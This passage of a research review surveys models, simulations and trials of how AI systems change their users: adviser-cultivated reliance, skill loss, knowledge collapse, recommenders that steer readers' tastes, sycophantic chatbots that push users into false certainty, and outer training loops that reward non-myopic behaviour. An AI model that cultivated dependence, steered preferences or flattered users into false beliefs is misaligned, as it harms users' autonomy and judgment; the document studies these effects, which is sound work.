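The person in that model never changes. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, the person does, through the share of their behavior that follows the advice. This reliance, written ε (epsilon), develops from one round to the next as

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds new reliance. The factor (1 − ε) makes reliance harder to build as ε approaches 1.

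In Oberman's example without fading, building reliance pays only if the adviser's discount factor γ is above about 0.909 and, at γ = 0.95, only in sessions of at least 16 rounds. In a relationship with no end, an adviser above the threshold builds reliance in the early rounds and then stops, because each message adds less than the one before and eventually no longer covers its cost. Oberman's formulas give these values for a user who starts with no reliance:

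| Discount factor | Rounds spent building reliance | Reliance when the adviser stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 459 | 0.99 |

Fading makes the investment less attractive. The threshold for γ becomes

c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

where c is the approval that a reliance-building message costs and α is the extra approval per unit of reliance. In the example, it rises from 0.909 to 0.917 if 1% of reliance fades per round. If 10% fades, the threshold is 1, so no adviser that discounts the future at all would find it worthwhile. People who recover that quickly are safe from deliberate cultivation, at least with these numbers.

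An adviser below the threshold gives only ordinary helpful answers, and Oberman assumes that these build no reliance at all (η = 0). Existing reliance then fades or, if δ is zero, stays constant. But Oberman's own illustration suggests that ordinary answers do build reliance, even when no message is designed to create dependence. A person asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone.

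It is easy to extend the model by giving every ordinary answer a small η. Oberman proves that if every message builds reliance at the same rate, reliance settles at

η / (η + δ)

With η = 0.01, this is 0.5 if 1% of reliance fades per round, and about 0.09 if 10% does. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so a myopic adviser and a patient one produce the same reliance if they give the same answers. Even the user who is safe from cultivation therefore ends up following the advice about a tenth of the time. Nobody knows what η is for an ordinary answer from a real assistant, and it might well be smaller for answers that include an explanation.

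Reliance on good advice can leave a person better off, so Oberman measures control by how much the person could still guarantee for themselves if the advice turned bad. In the simplest version of the model, they could guarantee a share 1 − ε of what they could achieve alone, or half when ε is 0.5. This guarantee falls even when the adviser only ever recommends what the person wants to do anyway, so a person can lose control in this sense without being made worse off.

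Even slight reliance on an adviser can do serious harm when the damage is permanent. Oberman describes a world with a good state and a permanent bad state, and an adviser that pushes toward the bad state in every round. A person who follows the advice 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being in the bad state after 100 rounds and a 95% chance after 300. These figures are a worst case because the adviser is as harmful as possible.

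### Skill that declines with disuse

Oberman's model leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which needs no incentive, and always compares the person with what they could originally do alone. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, make the decline of skill their subject. A worker with skill S does a share u of the work with AI. Skill grows toward the worker's full potential S̄ while they work unaided and falls toward zero while they use AI:

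rate of change of S = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

where κ (kappa) is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up at half their potential.

That figure depends on people forgetting as fast as they learn. Caosun and Aral report that their main results also hold when the two speeds differ, but the amount of lost skill changes a lot. If forgetting is four times slower than learning, the same analyst settles at 80% of their potential.

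A decision-maker, who may be the worker or a manager, chooses u to maximize the discounted value of output. In one version of the model, AI adds the same amount to output whatever the worker's skill. The following values come from that version, with the learning speed that Caosun and Aral use in their charts (κ = 0.3) and a moderately useful tool. Output without AI is 1, and γ is the decision-maker's discount factor per unit of time:

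| Decision-maker's γ | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 13% | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.61 | 31% | 1.21 | 0.90 |

Across these three cases, the early gain is largest where the later loss is largest. All three decision-makers foresee the decline and accept it because the gain comes first. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. If the tool added over 25% more than the table assumes, the decision-maker in the middle row would be better off in the long run too.

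Steady-state loss becomes an "augmentation trap" when AI leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than if nobody had adopted it. This can happen when the manager looks less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker outside the job. Workers who choose their own usage and accept a later decline are not in the trap, because they are neglecting their own future rather than suffering an externality.

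The model's results do not depend on how the AI was trained, because the AI is a fixed tool with no reward and the manager has the short horizon. A system trained to maximize output over ten years would cause the same loss of skill as a myopically trained one if it displaced the same amount of practice, and a myopically trained system would cause no loss of skill in a worker who used it only for things they never needed to learn.

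*The Augmentation Trap* also includes a threshold. When the value of AI depends less on the worker's expertise, workers can end up permanently far apart, with experienced workers reaching their full potential and less experienced ones losing their skill entirely. Small differences in a manager's incentives can decide which way a worker goes. An average over both groups would hide this split. Caosun and Aral point out that the model may understate the decline because it assumes that people keep using AI in the same way, whereas real users tend to check its output less over time. On the other hand, the model covers only one skill in one role and leaves out anything the worker learns in the time saved.

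*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to organizations, which can lose expertise that their managers have no reason to track. Managers who miss this loss are not making an error, because "the account in which it would appear does not exist." They can't detect it from early output figures either, since output rises at first whether or not the deployment is harmful.

Workers can lose skill without producing less. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models AI assistance and human effort as perfect substitutes. In this model, more assistance always shifts workers toward lower skill in the long run, but productivity falls only if skill decays fast enough when people put in less effort. When the decay rate is close to zero, nearly everyone ends up at the highest skill level and productivity cannot decline.

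### Knowledge that people hold in common

People who work something out for themselves often produce knowledge that others can use. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix one program, but a clear public explanation would help others who hit the same bug. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives people less reason to work things out for themselves.

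In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. Each person decides how hard to study their own case. This effort also adds a tiny amount to a shared stock of general knowledge, but people have no private reason to care about the stock. The stock loses value as the world changes. AI gives advice about the particular case and adds nothing to the stock.

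More accurate AI therefore reduces effort, which shrinks the stock. A smaller stock makes effort less useful, so people put in even less. Whether this process ends in what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which halving the payoff cuts effort to a sixteenth.

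The number comes from comparing two levels of effort when the stock, X, is close to zero. The effort needed to keep the stock at its current level is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the stock shrinks to a tenth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose falls only to a tenth, which is more than enough, so the stock grows again. With an elasticity of 6, the effort they choose falls to a thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking toward zero.

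If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is. Above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so a society needs a larger stock to avoid ending up with none. Past a critical accuracy, the outcome with plenty of knowledge no longer exists, and the long-run stock drops abruptly from a clearly positive level to zero.

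Acemoglu and colleagues also find, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare is highest when advice has some limited accuracy and falls beyond that point. In the limit of perfect advice, the benefit disappears, even if the elasticity is below 4. This follows from the assumption that advice about a case is useless to people without general knowledge. That assumption is too strong for many uses, since a patient, for example, can take the right pill without knowing any medicine. It fits better where a person has to interpret the advice or notice when it is wrong.

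The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge may also be wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs or faster algorithms. When they add a steady flow of AI-made knowledge to the model, the stock of general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. More accurate advice still lowers it, as long as AI doesn't fully replace what people contribute. AI might also help people share what they know, which raises welfare in the model. Their conclusion that very accurate AI drives the stock toward zero still holds if this help grows slowly enough with accuracy, but they don't show that it holds if the help grows faster.

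In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) criticize the model and the alarming summaries of it that circulated online. They stress that collapse is conditional, and that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves. They expect this to vary between fields, since professional standards and curiosity keep some people studying regardless of what AI can do. They also object that the model omits what people do with the time they save. If people systematically used that time for work that adds to public knowledge, the central mechanism would fail. Still, Kallel and El Louadi regard the erosion of shared knowledge as a credible externality.

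This model also leaves out the training horizon. The people in it ignore how their effort benefits others, and would do so whether or not the AI was myopic. Rewarding the AI for each user's long-term success wouldn't necessarily help, because each user gains from accurate advice even while the community loses.

### Recovery, thresholds and shared direction

Of these results, only Oberman's threshold for deliberate cultivation depends on the AI system's training horizon. Nearly all of them depend on the speed of recovery, which a short study would have trouble measuring. In Oberman's equation with η = 0.01 for every answer, reliance after five rounds is 0.048 if 1% fades per round and 0.040 if 10% fades, but it eventually levels off at 0.5 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Researchers would learn much more by taking the assistant away and measuring how quickly people return to their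 old habits.

Even that might not be enough if there is a tipping point. In the model of knowledge collapse with an elasticity above 4, a society can lose so much general knowledge that withdrawing AI completely doesn't restore it, because people who know little have little reason to learn more. Acemoglu and colleagues propose withholding AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then permanently limiting the accuracy of the advice, but they prove that this works only if the society is still above the tipping point it would have without AI. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible in any case. It would be hard to predict what follows a steady, modest decline, since it could level off by itself or be about to cross a tipping point.

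The models are much less informative about the direction of side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive it from a shared budget, but the others largely assume it. Oberman assumes that a message can't reduce reliance, Caosun and Aral assume that using AI displaces practice, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice replaces effort. Each assumption is plausible for an assistant that hands over finished work. For one that sets exercises and makes its users attempt them first, the direction could be reversed, and a small effect shared by a million people would then add up to a gain.

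## Simulations of drift under short-horizon training

Simulations can measure how much drift remains when no part of the training rewards it. To run one, researchers need a rule for how people change in response to an AI system, and they usually write that rule themselves. The results therefore follow from an assumption about people that the simulation can't verify.

### A news feed that changes its readers

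Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a loyalty score, which determines how often such readers visit, and an interest score for each type of article. Every round has six steps:

1. A reader arrives, more often from a loyal type than from a disloyal one.
2. The recommender, a small neural network that knows only the reader's type, puts one type of article at the top of the page.
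3. The reader clicks on an article, with a higher chance for topics that interest them more.
4. The recommender adjusts itself to predict that click better.
5. The loyalty of the reader's type changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
6. The type's interest in the topic of the top article rises by 0.003, and all its interest scores then shrink slightly so that their squares still add up to 1.

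The recommender learns only from immediate clicks, so its training horizon is a single round. Step 6 is based on experiments in which people were more likely to believe a news story if they had seen it before. Krueger and colleagues assume that belief leads to interest, which is a fair guess for fake news but less so for other content, such as cricket scores.

The rule in step 6 does little in one round and a lot over many. If a type of reader starts with equal interest in all ten topics and always sees the same one at the top, the rule gives these scores:

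| Times shown | Interest in the topic shown | Interest in each other topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random recommendations also change readers' interests, but on average only about a third as much as accurate ones do, and they move readers toward equal interest in everything. An accurate recommender narrows readers' interests because it keeps showing them what they already like.

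The audience also changes, because types of readers who rarely get articles that interest them visit less. After a few hundred rounds, a single type typically made up nearly the whole audience. The owner of such a site would see clicks become more predictable, but couldn't tell from the clicks alone whether readers had changed their minds or left.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. They trained 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the readers, and every ten rounds they replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. Compared with runs without copying, accuracy rose faster, the audience shifted faster, and readers' interests changed faster and by more. Accurate recommenders cause some of this change even without copying, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those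 from the runs with copying had caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether removing the control incentive stops the drift. Each recommender learned only from immediate clicks, so changing readers' interests could be rewarded only through the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They therefore calculated that score as if readers' interests had developed without the recommender. They tried three estimates of those interests: readers' original interests, the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and the interests that would result if each type's favorite topic became slightly more popular every round.

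Across 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each, all three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with almost no loss of accuracy. None stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues explain that interests drift faster when readers see the same topic more often, as they do when the recommender is accurate. In this simulation, a myopic recommender changes its readers more as it becomes more accurate, although neither its training nor the copying rewards the change.

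The drift that remained is about as pure an example of an unoptimized effect as a simulation can offer. Its size means little because it depends on the 0.003 in step 6, and its direction depends on the rule. If readers got bored with topics they saw often, the same recommender would broaden their interests, at least until it learned their new tastes. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made readers' interests unstable in this simulation.

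### Steered and unsteered shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. They represent a user's taste as a direction on a circle. Engagement with an item is highest when the item points the same way as the user's taste and negative when it points the opposite way. Users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and their tastes shift toward whatever such feeds would satisfy. The researchers adapted this rule for taste change from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

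The simulation is designed so that users with tastes near 270° choose more consistently than others, which lets a recommender get more engagement by moving people there. A weaker attraction lies at 80°. Users start at around 130°, and with random recommendations they mostly drift toward 80°. A recommender trained with γ = 0.99 drove them to 270° instead. One trained with γ = 0 pushed them in the same direction, but much less.

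To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues scored users' engagement with the items they chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have had after random recommendations. A recommender that pleases users only because it has changed their tastes gets a high first score and low second and third scores. Carroll and colleagues used the sum of the three scores to measure a recommender's quality. In the two penalized versions, training rewarded all three scores equally.

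| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after random feeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender's total is 35% lower than the myopic recommender's, which is 40% lower than the penalized long-horizon recommender's. These percentages understate the differences in how tastes shifted, because the totals include current engagement, where the long-horizon recommender did best. Without current engagement, the long-horizon recommender scores −1.17, the myopic one 4.00 and the penalized long-horizon one 10.78. On these scores, making the recommender myopic closes about 43% of the gap between the worst recommender and the best.

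It would be wrong to count the other three fifths as damage from unoptimized effects. The penalized recommender was also steering people, since it earned reward for keeping them close to their original tastes, and it ranks first on the same measure it was trained on. Random recommendations aren't obviously what a person would choose either. Carroll and colleagues use them as a rough substitute for having no recommender, and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

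Still, the pattern fits the theory. Steering produced the largest shifts, but even a myopic recommender with no reason to steer caused a smaller shift in the same direction. The penalty also worked better with a long horizon, because the recommender could then avoid a feed that would change people later instead of responding to the penalty only one step at a time.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real users may behave differently. Their simulated users, for instance, have to pick something from every feed and can't close the app. The researchers propose learning a model of users from past choices and using it to predict shifts before launching a recommender. Tested on the simulated users, the learned model correctly ranked the long-horizon recommender below its penalized version. But it overestimated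 the total for the long-horizon recommender, which was the worst one, at 8.91 instead of 6.33.

### Simulated shoppers and chatbot users

Later simulations replaced some of the handwritten rules with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys, starting from real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender showed every buyer five products. A language model playing the buyer picked one, and the recommender retrained on all the choices with the sole goal of predicting the next purchase. Every fifth cycle, the language model rewrote its description of the buyer's preferences based on the buyer's choices.

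All four recommenders that Yang and colleagues tested came to concentrate their recommendations on fewer products. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few products make up nearly all the recommendations. For one recommender on the toy data, it rose from 0.60 to 0.91. The variety of categories each buyer saw also fell in nearly every comparison, although one recommender showed buyers about 50% more variety among fine-grained toy categories than it had in the first cycle.

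The recommender's design strongly affected how much variety the recommendations kept. Two of the four were generative recommenders, which build a recommendation piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. By the last cycle on the office products, the average overlap between two buyers' lists was 0.11 and 0.06 for these two, compared with 0.22 and 0.14 for the two conventional recommenders. On the toy data, a larger version of one generative recommender kept more variety than smaller versions did. All four recommenders had the same short training goal, so the training horizon alone doesn't determine how much a system narrows what people see.

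The buyers had to choose one of the five products shown, so every new training example confirmed one of the recommender's guesses. Real shoppers can search for something else or buy nothing. Yang and colleagues also measured what the buyers saw, not whether their tastes changed, which is harder to measure. They ran each setup once and didn't compare the simulated buyers' behavior with real buyers', so they advise against reading the results as estimates of real-world narrowing.

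The simulation closest to chatbots uses a few equations instead of a language model. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), a user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favoring the true answer. With probability π, it says whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. The user then updates their belief as probability theory prescribes, but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

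The chatbot in this model has no goal of convincing anyone, and Chandra and colleagues describe any false certainty that develops as an emergent result of the conversation. A chatbot would behave this way if training had rewarded approval of individual replies and ignored what people came to believe after a hundred of them.

The model's rules explain how the belief can run away. If p is the user's current belief in the false answer, the probability that the next message supports it is

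0.4(1 − π) + πp

Messages that support the falsehood are more common than messages that support the truth when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. This threshold is a tipping point because each message that supports the falsehood makes the user more likely to voice it again. With π at 0.5, the tipping point is a belief of 60%. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models. When π is below about 0.17, there is no tipping point, but flattery still weakens the evidence for the truth.

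The simulations ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, this was very rare. To become that sure, the user needs to see 12 more messages supporting the falsehood than the truth, and an impartial chatbot would produce that surplus in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the chatbot only repeats the user's opinions.

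Another chatbot, used for comparison, made up random claims just as often, regardless of what the user believed. It also misled users, but significantly less often at every value of π above zero, which shows that flattery does more than spread errors. The comparison chatbot's errors don't depend on the user's belief, so their influence doesn't increase as the belief grows.

Restricting the flattering chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common but didn't prevent it. With two true facts to choose from, at least one favors the false answer in 64% of rounds, so the chatbot can often support a mistaken user without lying. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also helped but didn't solve the problem.

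In this model, the direction of the drift depends on the user. At π = 1, nearly all users become certain, half of the truth and half of the falsehood. The average belief therefore stays where it started, and a survey that tracked only the average would not detect the drift.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it is unsurprising that people are too. This counts against the idea that only careless thinkers are at risk. But for 100 rounds, their ideal reasoner has no friends, newspapers or other outside sources of evidence. An ordinary person who reasons less well may be safer because someone they know can tell them they are wrong.

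Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about using language models to make simulated people more realistic. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched each human participant with a language model given that person's demographic and personality data. The models reproduced people's changes of belief only under specific conditions, and accuracy depended heavily on starting from the right beliefs. Over many rounds, small errors can move a simulation away from that starting point. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that two identical simulated users can turn into different people when they talk to different versions of an AI system. It proposes checking for this using traits that a conversation can't change, such as the user's race.

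These problems are especially serious for research on drift, because a flaw in the simulator can look exactly like drift. Chandra and colleagues avoid them by using equations, and Yang and colleagues reduce them by tying each buyer to a real purchase history. Neither method shows that real people would change in the same way.

### How an outer loop can reward later effects

In the news simulation, copying the best recommenders favored those whose readers had become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues studied this with two much simpler tests, which they call unit tests after the small checks programmers run on single parts of a program.

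In the first, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on that choice and on the previous one:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is better if the discount factor γ is above ½, so a myopic learner should defect.

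Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners with γ = 0 stay myopic. A learner passes by defecting and fails by cooperating, because cooperation here stands for giving up reward now to change the world in a way that brings more reward later. For example, a recommender would be cooperating with its future self if it bored its readers today to make them more predictable next month.

The second test involves no explicit rewards. A learner has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner can therefore make its future task easier by accepting a larger error now.

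Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which replaced the worst-performing fifth of learners with copies of the best, based on their results on the last step of each interval. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward (γ = 0).

Large populations and short intervals made failure more common. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate unusually often, and copying then spreads its behavior. A shorter interval lets the outer loop copy more often before immediate training pulls the learners back toward defection.

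Learners failed even when the interval was a single step, although the outer loop's horizon was then no longer than the learner's. This happened because learners tend to repeat their actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is benefiting from its earlier choice. A learner that switches from cooperation to defection gets ½ once and then −½ at every later step, while steady cooperators keep getting 0. A ranking based on a single step therefore usually favors the cooperators.

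To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced copying in the outer loop with ordinary reinforcement learning on each interval's total reward. This version produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. So a longer time scale is enough to reveal the incentive, as is the correlation between a learner's present and past behavior.

That correlation can cause failures even without an outer loop. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the learner estimates the value of each action, usually picks the one with the higher estimate, and occasionally picks one at random. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and estimated each action's value as the average reward that had followed it. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the learner would settle on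 defection. But when a cooperating learner switches to defection, it soon starts receiving rewards of −½, the average for defection falls, and the learner switches back.

In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the learner with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous choice to cooperation. Without this, the learner always learned to defect. The result therefore mainly shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, and it gives little reason to think that such failures are common.

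### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and each moves to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, and in population-based training, where learners compete to be copied, that means helping a rival.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of plain learners, and it eliminated the failures of Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The method works as intended only if there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying. Otherwise, before the next round, learners return to places they have already changed.

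Swapping recommenders between copies of the news simulation failed to limit the drift in readers' interests. Krueger and colleagues found no significant reduction in drift when they combined swapping with population-based training. The copies start with identical readers, but each copy's readers then change differently, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping slowed the drift at first, because the constant moves made learning harder. Later, experience with many different audiences made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders caused more drift. By the end, readers' interests had changed more than they did without swapping.

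They also point out that learners eventually return to copies they have visited before, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

### Real processes that resemble the outer loop

AI developers train new models on data that earlier models helped to produce. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues studied this process in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). Their example is GPT-3.5, which was trained partly on web data from after GPT-3's release, including text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share. People tend to share good results and discard bad ones. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on outputs that pass such a filter pushes a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Nobody wrote this reward down, and developers may not know what it favors.

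One experiment demonstrated the effect of repeated selection and retraining with a small language model and three kinds of planning puzzle. In each generation, the model tried 1,000 puzzles of one kind, a computer program discarded the wrong solutions, and the model trained on the shortest correct solution found so far for each puzzle. After five generations, it solved about three times as many puzzles as at the start for two kinds and five times as many for the third. It also found longer plans. In a block-stacking puzzle, its plans went from mostly 20 steps or fewer to as many as 35. Because the filter was a program with a clear standard of success, the experiment shows that this kind of selection can be powerful, but not what human users select for.

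Corrêa and colleagues warn that a hidden reward of this kind could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in the filter could accumulate over generations. Whether the hidden reward reflects long-run side effects depends on when people apply the filter. If someone shares a recipe because it looks good, the reward reflects only the recipe, but if they share it after cooking from it for a month, the reward also reflects that month's consequences. A side effect could also influence the filter indirectly, since people who have come to depend on an assistant may use it more and therefore supply more of the data for the next model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

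The interval between generations may also shorten. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a repeating cycle in which a model collects experience while people use it, trains on what it has learned, and then collects more. Frequent updates add rounds of selection, but these would reward models for their later effects only if something in the collected experience depends on those effects, as it does when a company retrains a recommender on long-term viewing time.

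Companies also choose between versions of a product. Suppose a company assigns each customer to one of two versions of an assistant for three months and keeps the version that more people are still using at the end. This is close to population-based training with a population of two and an interval of three months. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that such a small population and long interval would make it harder to discover a behavior whose benefits come later. But a company with millions of users can detect much smaller differences between versions than a simulation with one audience per learner can, and its staff can deliberately test promising changes instead of waiting for them to appear by chance.

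Successive versions of an assistant usually serve the same customers, so a company gets something like context swapping without having to implement it. If this year's version makes people dependent, next year's version benefits, and a comparison between next year's candidates doesn't reward the version that caused the dependence. A three-month trial removes this protection for effects that appear within three months, because each customer stays with one version throughout. Slower effects are still shared among a company's own versions, but rival companies don't share all their customers. If one company's assistants slowly make people dependent and another's don't, the first company may keep more of its customers and have more money to train its next model.

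## Controlled experiments on people who use AI systems

A randomized trial assigns people at random to use a particular version of an AI system or none at all, so later differences between the groups come either from what they were assigned or from chance. Researchers can observe how real people change, whereas a simulation depends on an assumed rule for how they change.

A trial only shows the effect of whatever differed between its groups. Suppose people who had an AI assistant do worse on a test than people who didn't. The cause may be that help was available at all, since anyone who gets the answers practices less. It may be the assistant's style, such as a habit of handing over finished work or flattering people. Or it may be the short training horizon that produced that style. Because developers can also change a style with a written instruction and no training, a trial that compares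 styles can't show whether the training horizon contributed to the effect.

Many of these trials report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. If d is 0.2, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the other group. If d is 0.74, the figure is 77%.

### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The session lasted about an hour.

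The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74), which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. They found no significant difference in completion time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The immediate benefit seems to depend on details of the task. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group finished faster, but many in the other group got stuck on basic Python syntax. The main study gave everyone hints about the syntax.

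The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The AI group learned less of a new skill, but nobody in this trial lost a skill they already had.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

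People solved more problems while they had the assistant. On the last three problems, they solved fewer than the comparison group:

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone (AI group / comparison group) | d | Skipped (AI group / comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7%, not significant |
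| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

Wrong answers cost nothing, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

The first row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI group could easily pass that threshold because the assistant knew the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the comparison group, so more of the weak solvers probably stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before the assistant became available. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, and the effect on solving was less than half as large.

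Some of the remaining effect may be a reaction to losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the comparison group a sidebar too and taking it away at the same moment. But that sidebar only contained solutions people had already seen, so losing it can't have been very disappointing.

Liu and colleagues describe current AI systems as short-sighted collaborators, but their experiments compare people who had an AI assistant with people who had none. A printed answer key might have had much the same effect, so the experiments don't show that training on short horizons caused it.

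Both papers support the claim that AI systems cause detectable effects that a rating of the reply wouldn't capture. These effects appeared within an hour, so they are hardly late, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether they last for hours or days. Whether they are harmful depends on what people will need to do without AI. Liu and colleagues argue that a student who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, though they concede that fractions may seem like a job for a calculator. Shen and Tamkin point out that programmers have to understand code to catch the mistakes in what an AI writes.

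### When access to an assistant helped

Access to an AI assistant can also benefit users after the session ends. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes a supervised experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week, a much longer follow-up than in the experiments on programming and fractions.

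The same review describes a trial by Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 participants. ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. A trial of that size would probably not detect a difference as small as 0.27 standard deviations, so the two results don't conflict.

The obvious explanation for the mixed results is that people used the assistants differently. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mostly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin used recordings to sort their participants by how they used the assistant. Groups that asked for explanations or checked their understanding averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, compared with between 24% and 39% for groups that let the assistant write or repair the code. Each of these groups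 had only two to seven members.

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly wanted direct answers. These participants later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

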